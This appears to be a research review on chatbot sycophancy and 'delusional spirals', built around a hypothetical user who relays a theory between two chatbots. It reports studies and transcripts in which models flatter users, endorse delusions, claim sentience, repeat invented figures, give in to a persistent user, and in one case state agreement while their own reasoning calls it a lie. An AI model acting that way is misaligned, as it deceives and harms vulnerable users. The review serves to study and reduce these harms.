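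The findings about style should carry over better, because they don't depend on which side a model takes. The models also drifted from their assigned topics more than one might expect. In a debate only ten turns long, copies of Claude Opus 4.5 went from arguing to writing lines such as "Stillness shared". A model that brings its habits into a debate about public policy probably also brings them into a conversation about market towns.

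### Claude and Kimi

Most of the evidence on open-ended talk between different models comes from single transcripts. *Where does Sonnet 4.5′s desire to “not get too comfortable” come from?* reproduces a long one between Claude Sonnet 4 and Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. A person wrote Kimi's opening message, which said the two could discuss anything, and then let the models continue on their own.

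Claude brought up their nature as language models. Kimi's first reply was sober: "I don't experience anything like consciousness or deliberation as humans describe it." That denial stayed in both models' contexts but had little effect on what followed. Most replies praised the other model's latest metaphor and then made it grander. Kimi compared the two of them to a violin and its player, a weather system, and melting snowflakes. Claude called them the universe's way of keeping a question open. In later messages they described themselves as the cosmos learning to laugh at itself, and Kimi wrote that "we might be its first genuine comedians". Claude twice presented the conversation as proof of their thesis.

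This is amplification between two companies' models with no person in the middle. A modest question about whether a model deliberates became a claim about the purpose of the universe, and the only new material was the models' own prose. Of the cases here, it best fits the fear about Nadia's loop, because each model responded to the other's enthusiasm by going further. But it is only one conversation, chosen for the post to illustrate a familiar pattern. Copies of Sonnet 4 usually talked about consciousness anyway, so Kimi may have done little more than fail to stop it. Both models were also talking about themselves, so they had nothing like a map to check their claims against.

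The same post describes two copies of the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5, which began in much the same way, analysing their own analysis for seven messages. In the eighth, one copy wrote that there was "something almost too comfortable about it" and proposed a project that wasn't about them. They wrote a story about two damaged minds called Marigold and Lens, agreed that it was finished, thanked each other and stopped. When the author regenerated the eighth message twice, the copies again ended up telling a story together.

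This was self-play, so it can't show what a different partner would have done. To test that, the author kept the first seven messages and changed which model wrote the eighth. Kimi K2 also announced that it would break the pattern, but it and Claude then set each other increasingly strict word games until they were exchanging single palindromes such as "level" and "noon". GPT-4o carried on as before until Claude complained that they were going in circles and suggested building something. Two copies of GPT-4o never changed course and ended message after message with nearly the same sentence in brackets.

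These are single runs, but they suggest that one restless model can be enough to move a pair out of a rut. If so, a different model would be useful to Nadia in a way that a second copy of A might not be. But no model in these runs responded to the rut by checking a fact. Sonnet 4.5 proposed fiction, which is harmless when everyone knows it is fiction.

In another run, Kimi and Claude started from the beginning and agreed to mix analysis with make-believe. Early on, Kimi reported measuring that, with its own last internal state hidden, the error in predicting Claude's fell 0.17 bits below a baseline. A chatbot can't make such a measurement in a chat. Claude didn't ask where the number came from. It repeated the figure, added a margin of error and still cited it near the end, along with an 8.3 Hz frequency that Kimi had also made up. The two were openly playing a game, so neither was trying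 to deceive anyone. But a person who copied out only Claude's later messages would have found a precise figure that both models had used, with no indication that Kimi had invented it.

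## How much of the escalation comes from the person

In a relayed loop, unlike in self-play or mixed play, a person decides what to pass on. Those decisions could turn a modest theory into a grand one even if neither chatbot tended to exaggerate.

### The case for the person

Nadia chose the subject, the extracts and when to stop, and neither chatbot could have begun or continued the exchange without her. No spiral persona appeared in the trials where two plain copies of GPT-4o talked to each other, which also suggests that the person is a source of the escalation.

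In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million ordinary conversations with Claude, using software that summarises groups of similar chats so that researchers needn't read them. They looked more closely at 7,200 that could have left the user with a distorted picture of reality. Most of these users sought validation and built on whatever Claude confirmed, and few checked a claim against anything else. Claude rarely invented the false material and more often endorsed something the user already believed, with words such as "CONFIRMED". In separate feedback data, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations that could distort their picture of reality.

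But the sample is bound to make checking look rare. If someone tests a strange idea early and drops it, the conversation never becomes distorted enough to be among the 7,200. Fewer than one in a thousand of all conversations were severe cases, and we don't know how many other users had a similar idea and checked it. Two of the four researchers work for Anthropic, which has an interest in how much of the blame falls on users.

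People may also give agreement more weight than disagreement. In *What's the Difference?* (2026), an experiment on self-diagnosis with AI advice, people's confidence rose far more when the AI agreed with them than it fell when the AI disagreed. Yet they often changed their diagnosis when the AI contradicted them, so they weren't ignoring it. Nadia might well have changed her mind if B had objected, but in a relayed loop she has a good deal of control over whether she sees an objection.

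### Selection with unbiased models

Suppose each chatbot approves of Nadia's theory about the towns in 60% of its replies and expresses doubt in the other 40%, whether or not the theory is true. If she asks each chatbot once, both approve 36% of the time.

Now suppose she asks each chatbot up to three times, by rewording the question or regenerating the reply, and keeps the first approving answer. The chance of getting approval from a given chatbot is 1 − 0.4³, or 93.6%, and the chance of getting it from both is 87.6%. A friend who saw only the replies she kept would think the two chatbots were nearly unanimous.

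Selection can also make a claim grow. Suppose each reply is equally likely to narrow the theory by one step, leave it alone or widen it by one step (the steps are road, county, region, country and continent). If Nadia forwards every reply, the theory doesn't grow on average. If she collects three replies at each handover and forwards the widest, it widens the theory 19 times in 27 and narrows it once in 27. The average gain is two thirds of a step, so after six handovers the theory has widened by an average of four steps, enough to go from a road to a continent, even though neither model was biased toward grand claims.

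Choosing among replies also weakens the evidence. In the earlier example, a chatbot endorsed 90% of right theories and 30% of wrong ones. If Nadia keeps the most favorable of three replies, she gets an endorsement for 99.9% of right theories and 65.7% of wrong ones.

| | One reply from each chatbot | Best of three |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that both mildly positive chatbots seem to approve | 36% | 88% |
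| Average growth of the theory after six handovers | None | Four steps |
| Multiplier for one endorsement | 3 | 1.5 |
| Chance that the theory is right after two endorsements, starting from 1% | 8.3% | 2.3% |

These figures assume that a chatbot's replies to the same question vary independently. In practice, Nadia probably has less to choose from, because chatbots can repeat themselves. Ding found that GPT-4.1 usually repeated its answers to science questions.

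Replies in long, strange conversations may vary more. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) took 589 stretches of real conversations that had gone badly and had various models answer the users' messages again. In the original chats, 86% of the replies showed the delusional behaviour the team was looking for. When GPT-4o, which wrote most of the originals, answered again, 50% of its replies did. Some of this drop was inevitable because the team had picked the worst stretches. Still, a user who asked for another reply at those moments would often have got a less delusional one, and could then have kept whichever they preferred.

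Nadia also doesn't need variation if she selects sentences instead of replies, as she did with A's first answer.

### What the logs of 19 people contain

These examples show what selection can do, but not how often it happens. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) provides the best available evidence on real conversations. It uses the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, many of them obtained through the support organisation that Etienne Brisson founded. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, and where the model is known, it is usually GPT-4o.

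The team, which included a psychiatrist, read the logs and wrote descriptions of 28 behaviours, called codes. Gemini 3 Flash then scored every message for each relevant code from 0 to 10, with the three preceding messages for context. A message needed at least 7 to count as a match for most codes, and at least 9 for the most sensitive ones. To check Gemini's scoring, team members rated 560 messages themselves. Their majority verdict matched Gemini's 78% of the time, and Gemini agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another.

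The table gives average rates across the 19 people for some of the codes. The last column shows how many of Gemini's checked matches the human majority accepted.

| Behaviour | Share of that speaker's messages | Matches accepted by people |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot affirms or encourages the user | 65.0% | 15 of 18 |
| Chatbot finds grand significance in the user or their ideas | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Chatbot restates what the user wrote | 36.3% | 3 of 9 |
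| Chatbot endorses a delusion | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
| Chatbot claims or implies that it is sentient | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |
| User treats the chatbot as sentient | 20.6% | 7 of 12 |
| User endorses a delusion | 15.5% | 8 of 12 |

The paper gives the share of chatbot messages with some sign of sycophancy as more than 80% in one place and more than 70% in another. Even the lower figure is probably too high as a measure of flattery, because it includes restating what the user wrote, which any good listener does, and because people rejected most of the matches for grand significance that they checked. The figure for claims of sentience looks much more reliable.

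The study also has no comparison group. GPT-4o presumably praised many people who came to no harm, and without their logs we can't tell whether these 19 got more praise than others or reacted to it differently.

*AI's 'Delusional Spirals' (and What to Do About Them)* (2026), a research summary from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, describes a pattern in which the person presents a strange idea and the model affirms it. Some of the 19 cases fit this pattern. One person asked for mind-blowing insights into reality and got physics that became steadily less grounded. Another obtained a text meant to preserve the chatbot's personality, then pasted it into one conversation after another with the same product, revising it and choosing what to keep.

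In other cases the chatbot seems to have supplied the idea or defended it. One user came to believe they had invented a way to see the future after the chatbot explained some physics wrongly. Another showed the chatbot articles and reports from people they knew that contradicted the story, and it dismissed this evidence.

The study couldn't measure how people choose between replies. When a ChatGPT user asks for a new reply or edits an earlier message, the exported file keeps the old version as a separate branch. Moore and colleagues had to follow one branch per conversation, normally the one the user ended on, so their counts leave out the replies that people discarded. The files might still contain those replies. Comparing them with the ones people kept would be a fairly direct test of whether people favour the more exciting version.

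### Four pathways of influence

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026), by many of the same researchers, uses almost the same logs to model how each message affected later ones. People endorsed delusions in 15.3% of their messages and chatbots in 28.6% of theirs. These rates alone can't show who is leading whom, since a chatbot's message is often much longer and has more room for a delusional sentence.

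In the model, a delusional message can influence later messages along four pathways: from the chatbot to the person, from the person to the chatbot, from the person to their own later messages, and from the chatbot to its own. For the person, the equation is

log-odds of a delusional message = baseline + *β*₁*z*₁ + *β*₂*z*₂.

Here *z*₁ is the accumulated influence of the chatbot's delusional messages, and *z*₂ is the accumulated influence of the person's own. Each delusional message adds 1 to the corresponding total, and both totals shrink by a fixed proportion every time the person writes. The *β* values set the strength of each pathway. The chatbot has an equation of the same form.

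The next table shows how much a single delusional message multiplies the odds that each of the affected speaker's next three messages will be delusional. The figures are calculated from the average estimates.

| Pathway | Next message | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person to chatbot | 3.51 | 1.32 | 1.06 |
| Chatbot to person | 1.70 | 1.25 | 1.10 |
| Person to self | 2.13 | 1.76 | 1.53 |
| Chatbot to self | 2.60 | 2.07 | 1.74 |

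A person's delusional message has the largest immediate effect, but that effect is almost gone by the chatbot's third reply. The chatbot's influence on the person starts smaller and fades more slowly, though it is also slight after three messages. Both the person and the chatbot influence their own later messages for longer than they influence each other's.

New messages arrive before the influence of old ones has gone, so the influence builds up. On average, the chatbots' own earlier messages roughly tripled the odds that their next one would be delusional. The other three pathways raised the odds by a factor of only 1.3 to 1.5. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel, which keeps spinning after a person pushes it.

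They also report that the chatbots' accumulated influence on people was larger on average than the reverse, but the uncertainty ranges overlap. The chatbots also sent more than twice as many delusional messages. Per message, people had more influence on the chatbots than the chatbots had on them. Summed over all later turns, one delusional message from a person raises the chatbot's log-odds by about 1.6, while one from a chatbot raises the person's by about 0.9.

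To test whether the chatbots merely echoed people, Mehta and colleagues fitted a second model without the pathway from chatbot to person. In this model, a person's delusions depend only on their baseline and their own earlier messages. If that were correct, restoring the pathway would hardly improve the fit. The test statistic was 2,988, and a value above about 8 would have been enough to reject the simpler model.

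The chatbots' messages help predict what people write next, but the improvement per message is small. Across about 181,000 human messages, including the chatbots' messages makes each label about 0.8% more probable on average, and the test statistic is huge mainly because there are so many messages. The researchers don't report the opposite test, which would remove the pathway from person to chatbot, but their estimate for that pathway is far above zero. The logs are therefore evidence against both extreme views, that the chatbot only echoes the person and that the person only absorbs what the chatbot writes.

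One message can predict another without causing it. Suppose Nadia reads an exciting article about ancient roads and hints at it to A. A spells out the grand version, and she adopts it in her next message. In the model, this would count as A influencing her, even if the article had already convinced her. An experiment could separate these explanations, but deliberately drawing people into delusions would be unethical.

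The labels could also show some influence that isn't there. The annotating model saw the three preceding messages, so a wild reply from the chatbot may have made the person's next message look more delusional than it was.

The model probably also understates the person's part by resetting all four stores to zero at the start of each conversation, since people keep their beliefs when they open a new chat. Someone who arrives already convinced raises the baseline, so the model doesn't count them as influencing anyone. This matters for relayed loops, where the person connects one chat to the next.

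The 19 people are also in the study because they or their families reported that a chatbot had harmed them. The study leaves out people who got the same replies and dismissed them, so its estimates may describe an unusually responsive group. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026), an article on whether "AI psychosis" deserves its own diagnosis, treats a causal link between chatbot use and psychosis as not yet established.

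### Why good reasoning isn't enough

Even if the person does drive the story, they may not be reasoning badly. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility with a mathematical model in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. The simulated user starts 50% sure of a claim and updates perfectly by Bayes' rule. Each fact bearing on the claim has a 60% chance of pointing toward the truth and a 40% chance of pointing away from it. Each round has four steps.

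1. The user voices an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to their belief. A user who is 80% sure that the claim is true says so 80% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately receives two facts.
3. The chatbot reports one of them. With a fixed probability, the sycophancy rate, it reports whatever best supports the user's opinion, even if it has to make the fact up. Otherwise it picks one of the two at random and reports it honestly.
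4. The user updates their belief, on the assumption that the chatbot is impartial.

The researchers ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each sycophancy rate and counted how many users ever became 99% sure of the false answer. With an impartial chatbot, almost none did. The share was already significantly higher at a sycophancy rate of 10%, and it reached half at 100%, when the chatbot always backs whatever the user voiced first. A chatbot that made up random facts, regardless of the user's opinion, led fewer users to that level of certainty than the sycophantic one did. The feedback between the user's opinion and the chatbot's replies therefore adds to the harm done by false statements.

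Chandra and colleagues then prevented the chatbot from inventing anything, but it could still mislead the user by choosing which of its two facts to report. When the user voices the false opinion, each fact has only a 40% chance of supporting it. The chance that at least one of the two does is 1 − 0.6², or 64%, so a chatbot that flatters the user without lying reports a supporting fact in 64% of these rounds.

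Each supporting fact multiplies the odds of the false answer by 1.5, and each opposing fact divides them by 1.5. Starting from even odds, the user needs 12 more supporting facts than opposing ones to pass 99%. A user who keeps voicing the false opinion sees an average of 0.64 supporting facts and 0.36 opposing ones per round, a net gain of 0.28, and so passes 99% in about 43 rounds, even though everything the user read was true. If the chatbot flatters only some of the time, the evidence still favors the false answer once the sycophancy rate exceeds about 42%. Chandra and colleagues cite an estimate of 50% to 70% for leading models in 2025. In their simulations, the truthful chatbot caused fewer spirals than the one that could invent facts, but the number still rose with the sycophancy rate.

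The same arithmetic applies to Nadia's best of three. Whether a flattering chatbot or Nadia withheld the doubtful evidence, B receives only the favourable part and, like the simulated user, may treat it as a fair sample.

Warning the user only partly helps. The researchers gave a second kind of user full knowledge of the chatbot's strategy except for its sycophancy rate, which the user had to work out from the replies. These users spiralled much less often, but when the chatbot flattered them 10% to 50% of the time, they still spiralled significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot. At higher sycophancy rates, spiralling became less common again because constant agreement is easy to notice.

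Even with both the warning and the ban on invention, spirals were still more common than with an impartial chatbot once the sycophancy rate reached 20%. Truthful selection misled the warned users more than invention did, probably because it is harder to detect. A notice that chatbots flatter people would help Nadia more against a chatbot that praises everything than against one that is usually fair but occasionally leaves something out.

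Chandra and colleagues argue that if perfect reasoners are vulnerable, we shouldn't be surprised when real people are too. That is fair, but it doesn't show that real people are at greater risk. Someone who stubbornly ignored the chatbot would never spiral in this model, and real people can phone an expert or measure a road, which the simulated user can't. The Decoder's *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove* similarly points out that a single yes-or-no question is far from a real conversation.

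### What happens with real people

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) found the same effect of selection in people. In its experiment, 557 participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and tried to guess the rule, which was that all three numbers are even. GPT-5.1 then gave them more examples over three rounds. When the examples were random sets of even numbers, 29.5% of participants found the rule. That fell to 8.4% when the chatbot was told to choose examples that fitted the participant's guess, and to 5.9% when it had no instructions about how to choose. Without those instructions, participants' confidence rose about as much as it did with a deliberately sycophantic chatbot.

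The participants didn't pick the examples, so the fivefold gap between the random examples and the chatbot's usual behaviour comes from the chatbot's selection. But people can make the same mistake without help. In the original 1960 version of the puzzle, they made up their own examples and overwhelmingly tried ones that fitted their guess.

In a larger experiment with more reassuring results, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people a series of choices, such as how to invest or how much money to share with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the choice with an AI. The AI was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the person's leaning. Even so, among people who had leaned in opposite directions, those who chatted with the AI ended up 0.22 standard deviations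 closer together than those who didn't. A more flattering version of the AI reduced this effect but didn't push people apart. Conlon and Schwardmann also surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom had predicted that the AI would widen the gap.

They suggest that people expect flattery and discount it, much as the warned user does in the simulations. Consistent with this, participants who used AI at least once a week moved closer together than the others. The results are good evidence that flattery doesn't push most people to extremes in a short chat about an ordinary decision. They are weaker evidence about someone who has spent three weeks on a theory of their own, for which the chatbot has no familiar counterarguments to offer.

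### What a second chatbot could change

All the estimates of influence are for one person and one chatbot. With two chatbots there are nine pathways instead of four, and the two that link the chatbots run through the person, who can block or edit what passes between them.

The strongest pathway in the logs was the chatbot's influence on itself. In a fresh conversation, B has no earlier replies to be consistent with, which is the best reason to expect a second chatbot to help. But A's praise reaches B inside a message from Nadia, and people's messages had the strongest immediate effect on chatbots. B's first reply may therefore matter more than any other. If B endorses the theory there, its later replies will tend to stay consistent with that endorsement, and Nadia will have two chatbots reinforcing their own support for the theory instead of one.

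That is an extrapolation, because the estimates describe what users wrote, mostly to GPT-4o, and pasted praise may work differently. Mehta and colleagues also modelled only endorsements of delusions, so nobody knows whether a sceptical first reply makes later sceptical replies more likely in the same way.

The effect also depends on which chatbot B is. In *DelusionEval*, GPT-5.4 showed delusional behaviour in 15.6% of its replies to the harmed users' messages, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 64% and one version of Grok 4.20 in 70%. Compared with GPT-4o's 50% on a second attempt, which is a fairer baseline than the 86% in the original chats, switching to Gemini or Grok would have made things worse. A longer history also made a model more susceptible. An extra 100 earlier messages raised GPT-5.4's rate by about 4 points, even after the researchers allowed for how delusional the earlier replies had been.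 These models received the first chatbot's replies as if they had written them, so the figures may not carry over to pasted text.

B gives Nadia more replies to choose from, whatever B is like. If her theory is so weak that each chatbot approves of it in only 20% of replies, three replies from each give her a 74% chance of at least one approval.

Nadia could also use a second chatbot to learn what the first one leaves out. In the simulations, the truthful flatterer had two facts and reported the one that suited the user. Suppose A and B have the same two facts, and she tells A that she believes in the rule and B that she thinks the spacing is a coincidence. A reports the fact that favours the rule more and B reports the other, so she gets both. This works only if neither chatbot makes things up and she gives the unwelcome reply as much attention as the welcome one.

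## When a newly consulted model stops the story and when it continues it

Gemini rejected Allan Brooks's theory when he described it but endorsed it when reporters supplied part of his chat. The two trials differed in too many ways to tell why the responses changed. Later experiments that held more things constant suggest that how useful a second model is as a check depends on what it reads, what the person asks it to do and, above all, which model it is.

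### One history, five models

In the test that 404 Media reported, Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026, *“AI Psychosis” in Context*) gave five models the same conversation with an invented user. A researcher had created it in September 2025 by chatting with ChatGPT as Lee, a depressed and withdrawn man. Over 116 turns, Lee came to believe that the world was a computer simulation and that he was its administrator. The chatbot, GPT-5 Instant, took the name Anima, claimed to be conscious and helped him keep a log of evidence.

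Each model then received twelve new messages from Lee, each sent three times, with none of this history, with the first 50 turns and with all 116. In one message, Lee planned to stop his psychiatric medication, and in another he wanted to cut off his family. Human raters, who didn't know which model had written each reply, scored it for four risky behaviours, such as accepting the delusion as true, and four protective ones, such as challenging it. They rated each behaviour from 0 (absent) to 3 (strongly present).

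| Model | Average risk | Average safety | Effect of a longer history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 | Risky from the start, with no significant change |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 | Risk rose from 0.90 to 2.08 |
| GPT-4o | 1.51 | 0.37 | Risk rose from 0.77 to 2.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 | Safety rose from 1.96 to 2.79 at 50 turns, then fell to 2.47 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 | Safety rose from 1.71 to 2.71 at 50 turns, then levelled off |

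The same history made GPT-4o and Gemini worse and the two safest models better. GPT-5.2 Instant came out three months after an earlier model in its line had written Anima's half of the conversation, so a company can change this behaviour quickly.

With no conversation history, GPT-5.2 treated Lee's claim that he was the administrator as a metaphor and offered to help him write a "creative manifesto". Once it had 50 turns in its context, it refused to help him design experiments on the simulation and told him his interpretations were becoming fixed. Claude often stopped the story outright, apologised for its part in it and urged Lee to contact someone he knew.

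Gemini's failures are the hardest for a user to spot because they can look like caution. It urged Lee to keep taking his medication, but its reason was that this protected his ability to catalogue glitches in the simulation. A chatbot could make the same mistake with Nadia by advising her to test her rule in France before claiming that it holds across Europe. That advice sounds prudent but assumes that the five towns follow a rule.

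The researchers collected one reply for each combination of model, message and length. When they generated five more for two of the combinations, the replies mostly took the same position. The GPT-4o they tested was the original release from May 2024, not the more flattering version of 2025. As in the newspaper's test, each model received the earlier chatbot's replies as if it had written them, not as pasted text.

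### When more history helps

In *DelusionEval*, by contrast, a longer history led GPT-5.4 to give more delusional replies and to discourage self-harm less often. Moore and colleagues found that when users had expressed suicidal thoughts, the model failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of its replies, rising to 41.1% with 350 more messages in its context.

Both results can be right. With no history, GPT-5.2 had little evidence that Lee was ill, and the first 50 turns provided some. The conversations in *DelusionEval* had already gone badly, so the extra messages lengthened the context without adding much new warning. Claude's score in the other study also slipped between 50 and 116 turns, and in a few later replies it accepted parts of the simulation in order to argue against acting on them. A moderate amount of history may help a careful model detect a problem, but a very long history may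 weaken its resistance to the story.

Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, studied how quickly models start treating a user's beliefs as a possible mental health problem. They sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one a day, from a fictional user who starts with work stress and a question about online privacy and ends with psychotic beliefs. Each model wrote all the replies in its own conversation. Four psychology students rated whether each reply treated the user's beliefs as a possible mental health problem.

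Claude Opus 4.5 recognised the problem by day 5 and Sonnet 4.5 by day 6. Of their predecessors, Opus 4.1 took until day 21 and Sonnet 4 never did. GPT-5.1 Instant recognised it on day 7 and GPT-5.1 Thinking on day 14, but neither advised the user to take a break from the chatbot. A model can therefore recognise the problem and still keep the conversation going.

A model can raise the alarm too soon. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so on day 3, in the view of Sterna and colleagues, when the user had mentioned only stress, suspiciously well-matched adverts and a bad night spent worrying about surveillance. Their experiment had no comparison user with ordinary privacy worries, so it can't show how often these models raise false alarms. Without that figure, we don't know how much an alarm should worry the person who gets one.

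The newest model is also not always the safest. In the conversations that Moore and colleagues chose to test for endorsement of delusions, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite endorsed the user's delusion in 61.9% of replies, compared with 47.7% for the older Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The rate was 1.2% for GPT-5.4, 12.3% for Claude Opus 4.7, 32.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 62.3% for Grok 4.20. GPT-5.4 scored higher on the broader measure of delusional behaviour, at 15.6%, because that measure includes mystical themes, which made up most of its score.

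### The model in the test and the model in the app

Models already differed widely in 2025. In Spiral-Bench, a test by Sam Paech, the model Kimi K2 played a suggestible user for 20 turns and GPT-5 graded the replies. The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking* reports safety scores from 87 for GPT-5 to 22.4 for DeepSeek-R1-0528, which told the simulated user to lick a battery.

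Paech's test reached the models through developer interfaces, which most people never use. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, therefore also repeated 14 of its scenarios in the ordinary ChatGPT interface. Research assistants copied Kimi's messages into ChatGPT by hand and carried the replies back. These were relayed loops, except that the assistants did not choose what to copy.

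ChatGPT-4o behaved much better in the chat interface than through the developer interface, where it showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing delusions, and referred the user to outside help one fortieth as often. ChatGPT-5 behaved better through the developer interface, but the difference was smaller. In the chat interface, ChatGPT-4o showed about three times as much harmful behaviour as ChatGPT-5, but ChatGPT-5 still flattered the user nearly once per reply on average.

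ChatGPT-4o also amplified a story in one of the hand-carried chats, which was about vaccine conspiracies. It offered to draft a fictional whistleblower's memo as a thought experiment. Later it wrote that the memo looked like "a real internal leak" and suggested adding it to a case file for the user's mother. Nobody relaying the messages had picked out the exciting parts, although Kimi had instructions to play someone drawn to such ideas.

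A test result can also go out of date quickly. When tested through the same developer interface, ChatGPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as protective behaviour in August 2025, but the ratio had reversed by October. With only 14 conversations in each condition, the exact ratios are uncertain, but a change this large is unlikely to be due to chance. If Nadia picks B because it did well in a published test, she may be using a different version from the one tested, with different hidden instructions.

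The companies' own reports show no steady improvement in models released since July 2026. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 did about as well as Opus 4.8 in tests of user wellbeing and in long conversations. The later Claude Mythos 5.1 handled long conversations about as well as Mythos 5, but gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often. Anthropic also found that the safety instructions on claude.ai improved the model's answers, which is more evidence that answers depend on the product as well as the model. These are broad safety results, so they are weak evidence of how either model would treat a pasted theory.

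### The first answer and the twenty-fifth

A newly consulted model soon has a conversation history of its own. Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SPINE*, asked models 100 questions that each contained a false assumption, then had another model play a user who insisted for up to 25 turns that the assumption was true. A model counted as giving in only if it stated the falsehood as plain fact. The table shows how many of the 100 questions each model had got wrong or given in on.

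| Model | First reply | Within 5 turns | Within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2 | 25 | 65 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3 | 42 | 74 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 | 50 | 92 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 51 | 97 |

In one conversation, the simulated user insisted that traffic lights detect cars by weight. DeepSeek correctly explained that the sensors detect metal, but gave in on turn 12. In its written reasoning, it described agreeing as a lie and planned to add a corrective note, but it left the note out of its reply. Among the cases Tang and colleagues analysed in which a model gave in and its reasoning was readable, the reasoning still contained the correct answer 50% to 89% of the time.

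Real users would probably give up sooner, because the simulated one was told never to concede and to bring a new argument every turn. Claude Sonnet 5 also acted as the judge, though a person who checked 100 of its verdicts agreed with 88. The questions were about well-documented facts, so B's first answer about Nadia's towns will be right less than 95% of the time. But if she argues with B, its later answers will probably be worse evidence than its first.

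### A procedure for the second opinion

*Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* (eggsyntax, 2025) proposes a quick test with a second model for people who believe they have made a discovery with a chatbot's help. Each step of the test removes one way the second model's answer could depend on the chatbot or the person, but leaves another.

| Step | Dependence it removes | Dependence it leaves |
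|---|---|---|
| Choose a model that hasn't discussed the idea | The pull of its own earlier praise | Errors that both models share |
| Open a new account, or turn off memory and personalisation | What the model has stored about the person | Whatever the document reveals |
| Attach a document with the main claims and evidence | The momentum of the first chat | A's framing, if A drafted the document |
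| Don't present the work as your own | The tendency to please its author | The model's taste for model-written prose |
| Decide beforehand how much the answer will count | The temptation to explain away bad news | A weight that ignores shared errors |

With this prompt, the user asks the model for a 200-word summary, then for a judgement of whether the work is valid and new and whether the mathematics is correct. The user adds that some people do real research with language models and others only believe they do, and asks which this is. Finally, the user requests an email to the author, which implies that the author is someone other than the user.

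Mentioning that people fool themselves could push B toward rejecting good work. In eggsyntax's experience, models still give projects the benefit of the doubt, but the post gives no figures for how often models given the prompt reject sound ideas or accept bad ones. Nadia could estimate this roughly by giving B a few theories she already knows to be right or wrong, written up in the same style as hers.

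Readers' trials suggest that the choice of model still matters. One reader used the prompt on a deliberately cranky essay arguing that ageing extends lifespan. Gemini 2.5 Pro praised the essay, GPT-5 Thinking was more critical, and Claude Opus 4.1 came closest to the reader's opinion. Eggsyntax stopped recommending Gemini because its responses were flattering even with this prompt. Another reader had GPT-5 Pro compare a long machine-written text, which the model had helped revise, with several well-known essays. It ranked the machine-written text first, but under a different prompt the same text was classified as the work of a crank.

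Fixing the weight in advance matters because people can accept every approval and find a reason to ignore every rejection. The imaginary chatbots from earlier endorse 90% of right theories and 30% of wrong ones. If they answer independently and Nadia asks ten of them about a wrong theory, about three will approve. Counting only those three multiplies her odds by 27 and raises her confidence from 1% to 21%. Counting all ten answers divides her original odds by about 30,000.

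One reader objected that engaging with a model's arguments is better than committing to a verdict in advance. Eggsyntax replied that people who have been fooled already have plenty of feedback on details but lack an overall judgement. Nadia can do both by deciding beforehand how much weight to give B's verdict and still checking any specific fault B finds.

Eggsyntax also warns against taking B's criticism back to A, because A may respond with arguments for dismissing it. If Nadia wants to continue, she should ask B how to fix the problems it found. But the experiment with the stubborn user suggests that B may also start to flatter her once the conversation shows what she hopes to hear.

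None of these steps addresses errors that both models make, which is a reason to decide beforehand to give B's approval little weight and its rejection rather more.

### Three ways to ask about the same claim

Nadia could paste in her whole chat with A, only A's verdict, or just the claim and her measurements, without saying who proposed the claim. None of these experiments compared all three on one claim, but together they give some idea of what to expect.

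The whole chat includes the small-sample warning she originally left out, and it shows how a claim about one road became a claim about a continent. A careful model can use that history, but a weaker one is likely to continue the story, particularly if her message reads like the next turn.

A model's response can depend as much on the request that comes with the chat as on the chat itself. In a final message, Nicholls and colleagues revealed that the conversation was a test, mentioned real cases of harm and asked each model to evaluate what it had done. Gemini, which had been building on the simulation story, wrote that it had "reinforced, and systematized the delusions". GPT-4o defended what it had done. Gemini could evidently identify the problem when asked, although the message also hinted at the expected answer. Nadia could paste the chat as a document and ask which of its claims go beyond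 the evidence.

Pasting only A's verdict is the worst choice because it gives B a conclusion and some praise, but little it could use to find a mistake. Removing A's name probably wouldn't help much, since authorship labels had only small effects on average and the praise would still be there.

Nadia can best find out whether the theory is right by giving B the bare claim, because B then has no earlier verdict to repeat. But she might still choose a bad model. Without history, Grok 4.1 Fast confirmed that Lee was the simulation's administrator and advised him on recruiting followers. A bare claim also leaves out signs that the person is in trouble, which is partly why the safest models scored lower without history.

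She could therefore share only the claim in one fresh conversation to assess her theory, and share the chat in another to assess how she came to believe it.

### Checks outside the chat

Eggsyntax considers the stage after the second opinion more important, though it takes more work. In this stage, the person turns the idea into a specific numerical prediction, designs an experiment that could prove it wrong, publishes the prediction and the planned analysis, and only then collects the data.

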